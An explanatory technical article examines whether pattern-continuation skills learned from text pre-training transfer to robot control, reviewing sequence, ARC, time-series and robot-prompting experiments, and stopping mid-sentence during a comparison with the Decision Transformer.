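# Language pre-training as a prior for robot control: does pattern extrapolation in language models transfer to action?

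## What does it mean for text training to help a robot?

In language pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text over a very large body of writing. Large language models (LLMs) get much of their ability from this stage. Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked whether it also helps a network control a robot arm or gripper. Ordinary text contains almost no motor commands, but *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gave one reason to think pre-training could help. Text-trained models can continue sequences of numbers and arbitrary symbols, and that skill might serve as a prior for control. A prior here is whatever a model brings to a new task from earlier training, either in its starting weights or in how it responds to a prompt.

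### What a robot has to learn

A policy is the function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, write it as $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, the probability of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Run a policy for a while, log everything, and the log is a trajectory:

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, r_1, s_2, a_2, r_2, \ldots)$$

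Here $r_t$ is the reward, a number that scores each step against the task. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, normally by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning does this using only recorded trajectories, with no new interaction. Imitation learning uses no reward. Instead, a person demonstrates the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the network learns to reproduce the person's action for each observation. In end-to-end robot learning, a single network maps observations to actions, with no hand-designed stages in between.

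Control can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop controller fixes its actions in advance and executes them without checking the results. A closed-loop controller chooses each action based on the current state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot crossing a grid towards a goal. Without wind, both controllers take the same path and reach the goal. When wind pushes the robot off course, the open-loop controller misses the goal, but the closed-loop controller has an action for every cell and steers the robot back.

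Many learned policies fall between planning a whole motion in advance and reacting at every step. They output a chunk of future actions and run the whole chunk before they take in a new observation. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) describes tasks on which chunks of about two dozen steps work, while a policy that chooses a new action at every step fails almost completely. So a language model that can only write out a motion in advance could still be useful, although it can't respond to a disturbance such as a gust of wind.

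### Why borrow from text at all

Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) says that Diffusion Policy, a well-known imitation method, needs around a hundred demonstrations per task, and that even hundreds of demonstrations with one object will not generalise to other objects of the same type. Text was much easier to collect because, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out, people had already written the books, code and web pages for their own purposes, whereas a record of contact, failure and recovery does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator.

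*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need roughly 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model (VLM), a language model also trained to take images as input. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data. Simulation and online video are the obvious substitutes for robot data, but simulators get contact and friction slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a gripper drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet reliably recover precise finger and object motions from it.

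The one-year figure is badly out of date. *PrimeSim* (2026) pooled 30,110 hours of robot demonstrations, or about three and a half years of continuous recording. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used more than 100,000 hours. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours and says robotics is "no longer limited by data". According to The Robot Report, the company trained the successor, GEN-1, from scratch on half a million hours, or about 57 years. That would shrink Goldberg's gap from a factor of 100,000 to less than 2,000.

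Generalist made this declaration about its own product, and few laboratories have data on that scale, so a prior from language pre-training is still attractive to most of them. But the scarcity of robot data is a weaker argument for using such a prior than it was in 2023, and it may weaken further.

### How a trajectory becomes text

A language model reads and writes tokens, units such as word pieces or numbers. It assigns a probability to a sequence $x = (s_1, \ldots, s_n)$ by predicting each token from the ones before it (the $s_i$ are now tokens, not robot states):

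$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to the token that came next in the text. A user then supplies the opening tokens, and the model generates the rest one at a time.

Nothing in the formula requires the tokens to be words. Suppose a gripper works inside a box 40 cm on each side, with x running from 0.30 to 0.70 m, y from −0.20 to 0.20 m and z from 0 to 0.40 m. Each coordinate $v$ becomes an integer from 0 to 100:

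$$n = \mathrm{round}\left(100 \cdot \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}\right)$$

Four logged positions of a gripper moving forwards and down then look like this:

| x (m) | y (m) | z (m) | As text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 25 50 80 |
| 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 30 50 70 |
| 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 35 50 60 |
| 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 40 50 50 |

The prompt contains only the last column, so it doesn't mention units, the gripper or the cup underneath it. A model that picks up the pattern writes "45 50 40". Reversing the formula gives x = 0.48, y = 0.00 and z = 0.16 m, and the robot's ordinary position controller moves the gripper there. One integer step is 4 mm, so rounding adds an error of up to 2 mm on each axis. Mirchandani and colleagues used the range 0 to 100 for some of their sequences because the models they tested represent each of those integers as a single token.

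This is open-loop control if one asks the model for ten more rows and executes all of them. In closed-loop control, one asks for a single row, moves the gripper, measures where it actually went, adds the measured row to the prompt and asks again. Closed-loop control corrects errors, but every movement has to wait for the model.

The model learned the task from the four rows without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Mirchandani and colleagues contrast this with in-weights learning, which lets a model complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" from information it stored during training. A third method, fine-tuning, changes a pre-trained model's weights by training it further on data from the new task, which here would mean a large collection of such trajectories.

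### Three routes from text to control

The worked example uses prompting, the simplest route. The model stays frozen, robot data go into the prompt, and the model's continuation is converted into motion.

A second route is to initialise a policy with a language model's weights and then train it on trajectories. This is possible because a trajectory, like text, is a sequence. The Decision Transformer uses the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to predict actions from past states, past actions and the total reward still wanted. Hu and colleagues list several pre-trained policies of this kind, including one trained on Wikipedia before it learned to act. The finished policy may never read or write a sentence, so anything it gained from text is held only in its weights.

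The multimodal route makes the language model part of a vision-language model (VLM), which is then trained further on robot data to output actions. The result is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that take images and a language instruction as inputs and generate control commands directly, which excludes models that only choose among ready-made skills. It traces the now-standard design to *RT-2* (2023), a VLM fine-tuned on web tasks and robot data together. In this approach, text training is followed by at least two more stages, one on images and one on robot demonstrations, before the model controls a robot.

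These routes can overlap. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 issued low-level robot commands with fixed weights. This is prompting, but the models have learned from far more than text. The paper adds that the evaluations leave open whether the training included robot data, so nobody can yet attribute the results to language.

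### Extending a sequence and knowing what a fruit is

Text training might supply two different priors. The pattern prior is skill at continuing a sequence according to a regularity in the part already seen, and the knowledge prior is knowledge of what words and objects are.

The gripper example needs only the pattern prior. Suppose instead that someone tells a robot to pick up the fruit from a table holding a banana and a sponge. The robot's policy has learned from demonstrations to grasp both objects, but it lacks the fact that a banana is a fruit, and skill with number sequences can't supply it. That fact, in turn, doesn't help determine where the gripper should be a third of a second from now. A robot can therefore benefit from one prior without benefiting from the other.

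*RT-2* is the best-documented case of such a split. Web training made the robot better at generalising across objects and concepts, but it added no new motions. The robot learned new ways to use physical skills that were already within the range of the robot data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result for the VLA π0.5. Removing web data from the model's training had little effect on familiar tasks in mock homes but reduced generalisation to unseen object categories. The survey notes that web data carry semantic knowledge but not control parameters such as grasping force.

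The two priors would also reduce the need for different kinds of demonstrations. Knowledge of objects could reduce how many new demonstrations must be collected for each new mug or bottle, while a pattern prior, if it transfers, could reduce the hundred needed for a single task.

The boundary between abstract pattern skill and meaning is slightly blurred, because numerals have meanings too. A model learns from text that 45 lies between 40 and 50, and Mirchandani and colleagues acknowledge that their sequence-completion experiments rely on this. One test replaces the numerals with arbitrary tokens. Abstract pattern skill should partly survive the change, while anything that depends on meaning should collapse. The opposite test keeps the motion the same and changes the name or category of the object.

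### What to compare against

A robot policy initialised from language-model weights can succeed at a task even if the text training didn't help. Showing that it helped requires at least a comparison with a from-scratch baseline, which is the same network trained on the same task data from random weights. If the policy with language-model weights performs better, pre-training helped, but any other pre-training might have given the same benefit.

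*Learning from Failure* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter, though it tested video rather than text. A robot system averaged 52.0% success without pre-training on human video and 85.3% with it, a gain of about 33 points. Pre-training on a robot dataset of matched scale instead gave 61.3%. So about 9 of the 33 points were available from another source, and the other 24 depended on what the pre-training data contained. To show that text in particular helps, a study needs a similar third condition, such as starting from weights trained on images or artificial sequences.

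*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) varies the starting weights while keeping the inputs, training recipe and evaluation identical within each benchmark. To make the comparison clean, it gives every policy one image and one instruction, and leaves out the history of past actions. That design is sensible for measuring the knowledge in a VLM, but it can barely detect a pattern prior because the input contains no past motion to extend.

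Prompting has no useful from-scratch baseline, because a network with random weights outputs noise. The relevant comparison is with a simple extrapolation method, and the worked example above shows no advantage over one. Subtracting the third row from the fourth and adding the difference to the fourth gives "45 50 40" without a language model. A convincing test needs either regularities that simple methods miss or models that differ only in their training data.

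The effect of text is hardest to isolate in the multimodal route, because text, images and robot trajectories have all shaped the same weights. The developers of π0.5 tested a version without web data in the robot-training mix, but Dong and colleagues class π0.5 among the policies that start from a web-trained VLM, so even that version had already learned from a great deal of text and images. Isolating the effect of text would mean building the policy twice, once with a pretrained language component and once with one that starts from random weights, and keeping every later stage identical. GEN-1 suggests that a policy trained on half a million hours of robot data can do without a pretrained prior, but there is no copy of the same network started from language weights to compare it with, so it cannot show whether text would have made the policy better or allowed it to learn from fewer hours.

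## Can a language model continue patterns that are not language, and why?

A pattern prior can help a robot only if text-trained models have one. Mirchandani and colleagues tested for one with puzzles, number sequences and robot tasks. Their best model was usually text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in late 2022. The results are dated because it answered immediately, without the long reasoning that most models now produce first. They are still useful because a model that answers immediately must be getting the pattern fairly directly from the prompt, while it is much harder to tell how a 2026 model reaches its answer.

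### Swapping digits

In a sequence transformation, the prompt pairs several inputs with outputs and then gives a new input. In one of the paper's examples, the intended rule is to swap the first two digits and drop the third. The prompt pairs 5 3 0 with 3 5, 7 6 1 with 6 7, and 9 2 3 with 2 9. Given 4 8 5, the model should write 8 4.

Those three pairs also fit a second rule. In each, the first digit is larger than the second, so "put the first two digits in ascending order and drop the third" also works, and it turns 4 8 5 into 4 8. A model that has learned from text that 4 comes before 8 could follow either rule. Replacing the digits with meaningless symbols would leave only the swapping rule, because the symbols have no order. What a model has learned about numbers can therefore make it worse at continuing a pattern as well as better.

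Mirchandani and colleagues tested this skill at scale on problems generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rules that randomly combines simple parts into long expressions. The parts were operations such as reverse, swap, repeat and remove. Problems ranged from 1 to 32 tokens and from 0 to 31 operations, with 100 problems at each combination. On average, text-davinci-003 solved 75% of them, and the smallest model, text-ada-001, solved 39%.

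Problems with zero operations only require the model to copy its input, and they make up 6 of the 21 combinations. A model that could only copy, but did so perfectly, would score 29%. The small model's 39% is only 10 points higher. The large model scored 75% overall, but its accuracy fell steeply as the number of operations grew. At 32 tokens, it solved 74% of the problems with one operation, 32% with three and 14% with seven.

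The paper also tested DreamCoder, a system that searches for a short program that fits the examples. DreamCoder solved about 76%, averaged over the same combinations, when its building blocks were the generator's operations, and about 56% when they were general-purpose list operations. The language model roughly matched the 76% result, although its prompt didn't list the generator's operations.

### Puzzles on a grid

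The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, is much harder. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, up to 30 cells on a side, in which every cell has one of ten values. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or factual knowledge. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

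Mirchandani and colleagues turned each grid into text by writing out its digits row by row. This makes shapes hard to recognise. In a grid ten cells wide, the cell below any given cell comes ten cells later in the text, so a vertical line becomes a digit that recurs every ten cells.

| Model | ARC puzzles solved (of 800) | Grammar problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 85 | 75% |
| text-davinci-003, random tokens for digits | 44 ± 6 | 58 ± 1% |
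| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 77 | not reported |
| text-davinci-002 | 64 | 69% |
| PaLM | 42 | 74% |
| text-davinci-001 | 11 | 60% |
| text-ada-001 | not reported | 39% |

The language model solved 85 of 800 puzzles, about 11%. That was more than some systems that search for programs in a hand-designed language solved, but fewer than the 130 solved by a brute-force search over hand-designed grid operations.

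The number of puzzles solved rose from 11 with text-davinci-001 to 64 with text-davinci-002. OpenAI based the later model on code-davinci-002, which was trained on both text and code. Other things also changed between the two models, so the comparison doesn't show that code caused the improvement. But the "language pre-training" in these results includes a lot of material that isn't prose, and code is full of lists and tables of numbers.

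### Why the spaces between digits matter

Many researchers had overlooked ARC as a test for language models because early scores were close to zero. Mirchandani and colleagues traced the low scores to formatting. A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may turn "8686" into "86" and "86". The model receives one vector for each token, and the vector for "86" doesn't explicitly show that the token contains an 8 and a 6.

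Suppose a puzzle turns 8686 into 6868 and then gives 7979. Swapping the digits in each pair gives the answer, 9797. If the tokenizer groups the digits in pairs, however, the model receives token A twice, then token B twice, and must predict what follows token C twice, with no sign that any digits were swapped. Putting a space before every digit usually restores the pattern, because each digit then gets its own token.

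So a model can score low on a pattern test because tokenization broke up the pattern in its input. The same can happen with robot data, where a coordinate such as 0.4375 may be split into tokens that don't line up from one row to the next.

### Replacing digits with random tokens

Chollet's public puzzles had been online for years, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training text. To check, Mirchandani and colleagues replaced each digit with a token drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. An 8 might become "falls" and a 9 "Chev". Across five random alphabets, text-davinci-003 still solved an average of 44 puzzles.

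Memorising an answer as a string of digits does not help when the correct output is a string of word fragments that nobody has written down before. In principle, a model could recognise the task despite the changed symbols, recall the digits and translate them, but that would also take considerable skill with patterns. The figure of 44 is therefore the better estimate of what the model could do without memory.

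With random tokens, the model solved only about half as many ARC puzzles as the 85 it solved with digits. It may have memorised some of the lost puzzles. Others may have depended on familiarity with digits, or on knowing that 3 is more than 2 when a puzzle involves counting. The ARC result can't separate these explanations. The grammar problems were new, though, so memorisation can't explain why random tokens cut the model's score on them from 75% to 58%.

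A finer breakdown of the scores includes a set of figures that appears to come from the random-token run, since it averages 58%. There, the model failed 8% of the time at copying a single token, a task it never failed with digits. On patterns with eight tokens and three operations, the solve rate fell from 95% with digits to 62% with random tokens. Random tokens seem to cause a small fixed loss of accuracy and a larger one that grows with the difficulty of the pattern. The paper calls the ability "token mapping invariance", which is too strong a name because accuracy drops this much when the tokens change.

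In a further experiment, the researchers invented token vectors outside the model's vocabulary by sampling from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the real ones. They tested these on a version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). After sequences like 1 2 2 1 and 3 4 4 3, the model had to complete 7 8 8 with 7, with an invented vector standing in for each number. It did about as well as with real tokens, and its performance fell only when the researchers doubled the spread. The invented vectors can't have had any meaning for the model, so at least for very short patterns, it must have been using the arrangement alone.

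### Continuing a wave

A robot's motion is closer to a curve than to a grid puzzle. Mirchandani and colleagues sampled the sine wave $a \cdot \sin(bx)$, rounded the values to integers from 0 to 100, and gave the models three or five periods to continue. Several models continued the wave almost perfectly. Larger models and longer prompts generally gave smaller errors.

Two variants, the growing wave $ax \cdot \sin(bx)$ and the shrinking wave $\frac{a}{2^x}\sin(bx)$, were harder. A model can continue a plain sine wave by copying an earlier period, but the growing wave soon reaches values that are not in the prompt. To produce them, the model has to rely on the order of the integers, which random tokens lack. Robot control would often need this kind of extrapolation.

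The paper acknowledges that standard regression would fit these curves easily. It measured error with dynamic time warping, which stretches one curve in time to match the other before comparing them. This is a sensible way to compare shapes, but it gives little or no penalty to a prediction that has the right shape and arrives slightly too early or late, an error that could make a robot miss a moving object.

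### ARC in late 2026

Models now solve almost all of the puzzles that text-davinci-003 mostly failed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a results page from the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the current name for the original set, and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the foundation's 2026 competition scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The best scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

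Very little of this performance comes from direct completion. When Chollet announced the results of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, he put GPT-4o, which answered without extended reasoning, at 5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize lists an early version of o3, which reasoned at length, at 75.7%. Scores also rise with reasoning effort within a single model. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports ARC-AGI-2 scores of 46% at low effort, 56% at high and 61.4% at maximum. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, the scores range only from 84% to 89%, but even the low setting uses reasoning, so the 84% doesn't measure what a model can do by simply continuing the prompt.

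Models can use very different amounts of reasoning on the same puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. While reasoning, a model can propose a rule, test it on the examples and try another if it fails. Some systems do this in code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one in which several agents built on a language model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another component revises the candidate answers. The system scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

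The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved between requests. The model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also improved on the public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%, when it kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations.

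These scores show that current models can find abstract rules far better than the models of 2023, but not that they have improved nearly as much at the older ability of continuing a pattern directly. This matters for robots because an arm that needs a new command several times a second can't wait for a model to generate 138,000 tokens.

Models can also solve some ARC puzzles without training on text. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights on every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters and no language pre-training, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

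These small, specialized networks must train on ARC puzzles before they can solve any, whereas text-davinci-003 solved its 85 with no weight updates. If text training has a distinct advantage here, it is that the model can immediately solve some problems of a type it was not built for.

### How a transformer can copy a pattern it has never seen

The best-understood link between training to predict the next word and solving grid puzzles is a small circuit that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

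A transformer consists of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. A head lets one position in the text collect information from earlier positions. Position $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, every position $j$ up to $i$ offers a key vector $k_j$, and the head gives position $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d})}$$

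where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that position.

Suppose "Chev" was followed by "falls" earlier in a prompt, and the prompt now ends in "Chev" again. An induction head predicts "falls" in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a head at each position looks at the token just before it and copies in that token's identity. The position that holds "falls" now also carries the information that "Chev" came before it.
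2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "Chev" sends out a query for positions that came after a "Chev". The earlier "falls" matches, and gets most of the weight.
3. The head copies the token it found there into the prediction, which raises the probability of "falls".

These steps work regardless of what "Chev" means, because the circuit only has to detect that two tokens are the same. This explains how a language model could still continue some patterns made of random tokens or even invented vectors.

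Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, at the same time as models get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, disabling these heads removed most of this ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

Literal copying doesn't solve many of the problems above, though. After 7 8 8, an induction head would predict 8, because 8 followed the previous 8, but the answer is 7. The model has to learn from the previous sequences which position in the current sequence to copy from. Olsson and colleagues found heads that match similar text instead of identical text, including some that worked on translation and on a simple abstract pattern. A similar mechanism probably explains the harder cases, but this is far from a complete account of how text-davinci-003 rotated a shape on a grid.

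### What in text might teach it

Induction heads explain how a network could do this, but not why it would learn to. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason in the statistics of words.

Words are bursty, so a surname may be absent from a thousand documents and then appear twenty times in one. Word frequencies also roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $r$-th most common word appears with a frequency proportional to $1/r$, so a few words are very common and most are rare. A model can store what usually follows a common word in its weights, but it has little stored about a rare surname, and the best guide to what comes next is how the current document has used the name so far.

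Chan and colleagues tested this idea without text. They trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and labels, each followed by a character to label, and varied the statistics of the sequences. They tested in-context learning on characters absent from training, with labels assigned afresh in each prompt. The networks learned to use the prompt when the same characters recurred in bursts and when there were many rare characters. With other statistics, they mostly memorised the labels in their weights and did not use the prompt. When character frequencies were skewed about as much as word frequencies in natural language, a network could both use the prompt and recall memorised labels. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, did not learn to use the prompt from the same data.

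This is a good explanation for the random-token results. A model trained on millions of documents containing unfamiliar names has had a lot of practice with tokens it has learned almost nothing about. But the experiment also weakens the case for text, because the data were pictures and their statistics produced the effect. Any data with the same statistics might produce the same ability.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) showed how far in-context learning can go, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained transformers from scratch on prompts of the form

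$$x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \ldots, x_k$$

in which $f$ was a new function each time and the network had to predict $f(x_k)$. For linear functions of 20 variables, the trained network was about as accurate as least squares, the standard statistical method, which needs 20 examples to pin down such a function. It also did well on small decision trees and neural networks.

So a transformer can learn to do something like regression while it processes a prompt. But these networks were trained on millions of prompts of exactly this kind and on no language, so the experiment does not show whether training on text produces the same ability.

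In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on a mixture of function families, such as linear functions and sine waves. When a prompt came from one of these families, a transformer identified the family and predicted almost as well as one trained on that family alone. It often predicted badly when the prompt came from the sum of a linear function and a sine wave, even though it could handle each separately.

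If text-trained models are limited in the same way, their success on a robot trajectory depends on whether their training data contained something similar enough. Web text includes many number tables, code and data files, and is far more varied than the data in these small experiments, so large language models may be less limited. I still expect the limit to matter for motions with contact, where the arm moves smoothly until it touches something and then follows a different rule.

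### Forecasting numbers over time

The position of a robot's gripper is a time series, like temperature or electricity demand, and forecasters have tested language models on many more time series than roboticists have. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote each series as a string of digits and asked GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 to continue it. With no training on the data, the models often matched or beat purpose-built forecasting methods. Tokenization mattered here too, and for GPT-3 the researchers put spaces between digits so that each became its own token. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3, which they attribute partly to how it tokenizes numbers and partly to its later training as a chat assistant.

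Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Learn Governing Principles of Dynamical Systems*, used series generated by known equations. One was the logistic map,

$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t(1 - x_t)$$

which produces erratic-looking values for some choices of $r$ even though each value exactly determines the next. LLaMA-2's predictions improved steadily as the prompt got longer, with the error falling roughly as a power of the prompt's length. The model had received no description of the system.

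Simple copying could explain this result without the model having worked out the equation, although the paper's title implies that it did. In *Context Parroting* (2025), Zhang and Gilpin tested a method that finds the earlier stretch of a series most similar to the latest one and copies whatever came next. The method has no parameters to train and no built-in physics. On a range of dynamical systems, it predicted better than leading foundation models for time series, which are large networks pre-trained on many series, and it used a tiny fraction of the computation. Zhang and Gilpin compare it to an induction head. Copying also improves with prompt length, because a longer prompt contains closer matches.

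Most of the models in that comparison were trained on time series instead of text, so it isn't a direct test of LLaMA-2, but it supplies a baseline that most studies of language models and numerical patterns lack. Unlike a plain sine wave, the growing wave can distinguish copying from extrapolation, and so could a robot motion that never passes through the same positions twice.

### Taking the language model out

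Prompting needs no training data, but many forecasters have instead built a language model into a larger network and trained that network on the series they want to predict. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three such systems in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* In each, new input layers turn a stretch of numbers into vectors, a pre-trained language model processes the vectors, and new output layers produce the forecast.

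The researchers deleted the language model, or replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, and trained the system again. Accuracy did not fall, and in most cases it improved, while training became much faster. Starting the language model from random weights did not reduce accuracy either. The pre-trained weights gave no clear advantage even with only a tenth of the training data, when a prior should help most.

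This comparison with a model trained from scratch, which prompting experiments can't include, weakens the case for the pattern prior. It is consistent with the findings of Gruver and colleagues, because a frozen model may continue a series sensibly from a prompt even if a small network may learn everything useful about that kind of series from a modest amount of data. Standard forecasting datasets have strong daily and weekly cycles, which are among the easiest patterns to learn. New input layers may also encode numbers in a form that bypasses whatever the language model learned about digits. The same may happen in a robot policy that starts from language-model weights and receives joint angles through a new input layer.

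### Learning patterns before words

If language models learn to continue patterns from the statistics and structure of text, artificial data with the right structure should also teach this skill. Several groups have tested this by training a network on abstract sequences before training it on text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used strings of matched brackets from a formal language. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed about a third fewer tokens in total to predict English as well as one trained only on text.

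In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters first on sequences generated from formal languages and other simple algorithms, then on natural language, code or informal mathematics. The generated sequences made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data. With them, the models reached the same loss, the standard measure of prediction error, using 55% of the original data for natural language, 67% for code and 86% for informal mathematics. The early training left useful structure in the attention layers, which mattered most for code, and in the layers between them, which mattered most for language.

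A very small amount of meaningless symbolic data can therefore replace a large amount of text, at least for some of what a model has to learn. Because this data contains no vocabulary or facts, it must have taught the models something more general that they would otherwise have learned slowly from words, such as how to track and recall earlier parts of a sequence. Jiang and colleagues see this as a step towards separating acquiring knowledge from reasoning.

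These results show transfer from abstract patterns to language, while the robot proposal needs transfer from language to abstract patterns and then to motion. Transfer in both directions would make sense if a model uses the same circuits for both kinds of data, but success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other. The results also make artificial sequences a serious alternative to text for pre-training a policy, and researchers have already compared the two in offline reinforcement learning.

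## Can pattern continuation control a robot without any training?

Mirchandani and colleagues gave frozen language models six control tasks. In two, the model had to finish a motion that had already begun. In the other four, the prompt also recorded how well earlier attempts had gone, and the model had to use those records to do better. The prompts consisted of numbers and separators and didn't describe the robot or the task, so the model had little information besides the pattern.

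### Finishing a motion

For table sweeping, a person held the robot's arm and guided it through nine sweeps across a table. About three times a second, the researchers logged the position (three numbers) and orientation (four numbers) of the end effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. They converted each number to an integer from 0 to 100. They recorded 30 demonstrations of 20 to 30 seconds each, gave the model the first two-thirds of each one, and compared its continuation with the remaining third.

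Of the models tested, text-davinci-003 came closest to the person's motion, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. But the test compared language models only with each other. Sweeping is repetitive, so a program that replayed an earlier sweep might also have scored well, especially since the error measure was again dynamic time warping, which doesn't penalize bad timing.

In the whiteboard task, a script made the robot draw loops that followed

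$$x(t) = a_x\cos(bt) + d_x, \qquad y(t) = a_y\sin(bt) + c_y t + d_y$$

The model received two loops, logged five times a second as integers from 0 to 300, and had to generate the third. The term $c_y t$ makes this harder than copying, because after one full loop $x$ returns to its old value but $y$ has moved by $2\pi c_y/b$. The model has to infer that shift and add it. The researchers show three attempts at each of three loop widths. The third loop generally had the right shape, though its finer details were often wrong. Copying the second loop and adding the shift between the first two would have been almost exact, but the paper doesn't include that baseline either.

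### A marker and a cup

In the next task, a robot arm had to bring a marker to a cup. The reward rose towards 100 as the arm's final position got closer to the cup. The researchers took a trajectory that reached the cup and made four worse versions of it, in which the arm stopped 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way there. In the sample prompt, these versions have rewards of 71, 72, 80 and 90. The prompt lists each trajectory on its own line after its reward, with the best one last, and ends with "100:" and the starting position.

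The best example in that prompt moves from 104 83 123 to 118 78 109 and stays there. To get a reward above 90, the model has to write a path that moves in the same direction but stops later. text-davinci-003 could do this to some extent. The researchers ran 11 trials, each with the cup in a different place. They also tried shuffling the trajectories and removing the rewards, and found that the pattern across trajectories was crucial.

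The effect of line order suggests that the model was partly continuing a progression down the page, in which each trajectory went further than the one above. If the model had inferred what the rewards meant, shuffling the lines should have made little difference, because each reward would still have come before its trajectory.

This is real extrapolation, but the setup made it easier. All four examples led towards the cup, and a program that extended the line through the last two stopping points would probably have got close to the cup too.

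### One prompt from start to finish

In the grid task, an agent started in the middle of a 9×9 grid and had 20 moves to reach a hidden goal. Its reward was $100 - 10d$, where $d$ was its final distance from the goal. The prompt began with trajectories from an agent that moved at random.

Here is an invented example with only four moves per episode. The goal is at (6, 6), and moves are coded as 1 for right, 2 for up, 3 for left, 4 for down and 5 for staying put.

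```
59: 4 4, 3, 3 4, 2, 3 5, 3, 2 5, 5, 2 5
78: 4 4, 4, 4 3, 1, 5 3, 5, 5 3, 2, 5 4
86: 4 4, 2, 4 5, 3, 3 5, 1, 4 5, 1, 5 5
98: 4 4,
```

Each line gives a reward, then alternates positions with moves. The first agent moved left and finished at (2, 5), about 4.1 cells from the goal, so it earned 59. The third finished at (5, 5) and earned 86. The last line is the request, which consists of a target reward and the starting position. The target is the best reward so far plus a random bonus of up to 20, which here comes to 98.

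Suppose the model writes "1". The agent moves right to (5, 4), the program adds the move and the new position to the last line, and the model chooses again. If its next three moves are 1, 2 and 5, the agent finishes at (6, 5), one cell from the goal. That earns 90, so the program changes the 98 to 90 and keeps the line below the one for 86. Next time, the program will request more than 90. If the agent had instead gone right four times, it would have finished at (8, 4) and earned 72, and the program would have put its line between those for 59 and 78.

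This procedure closely resembles a Decision Transformer, which chooses each action according to

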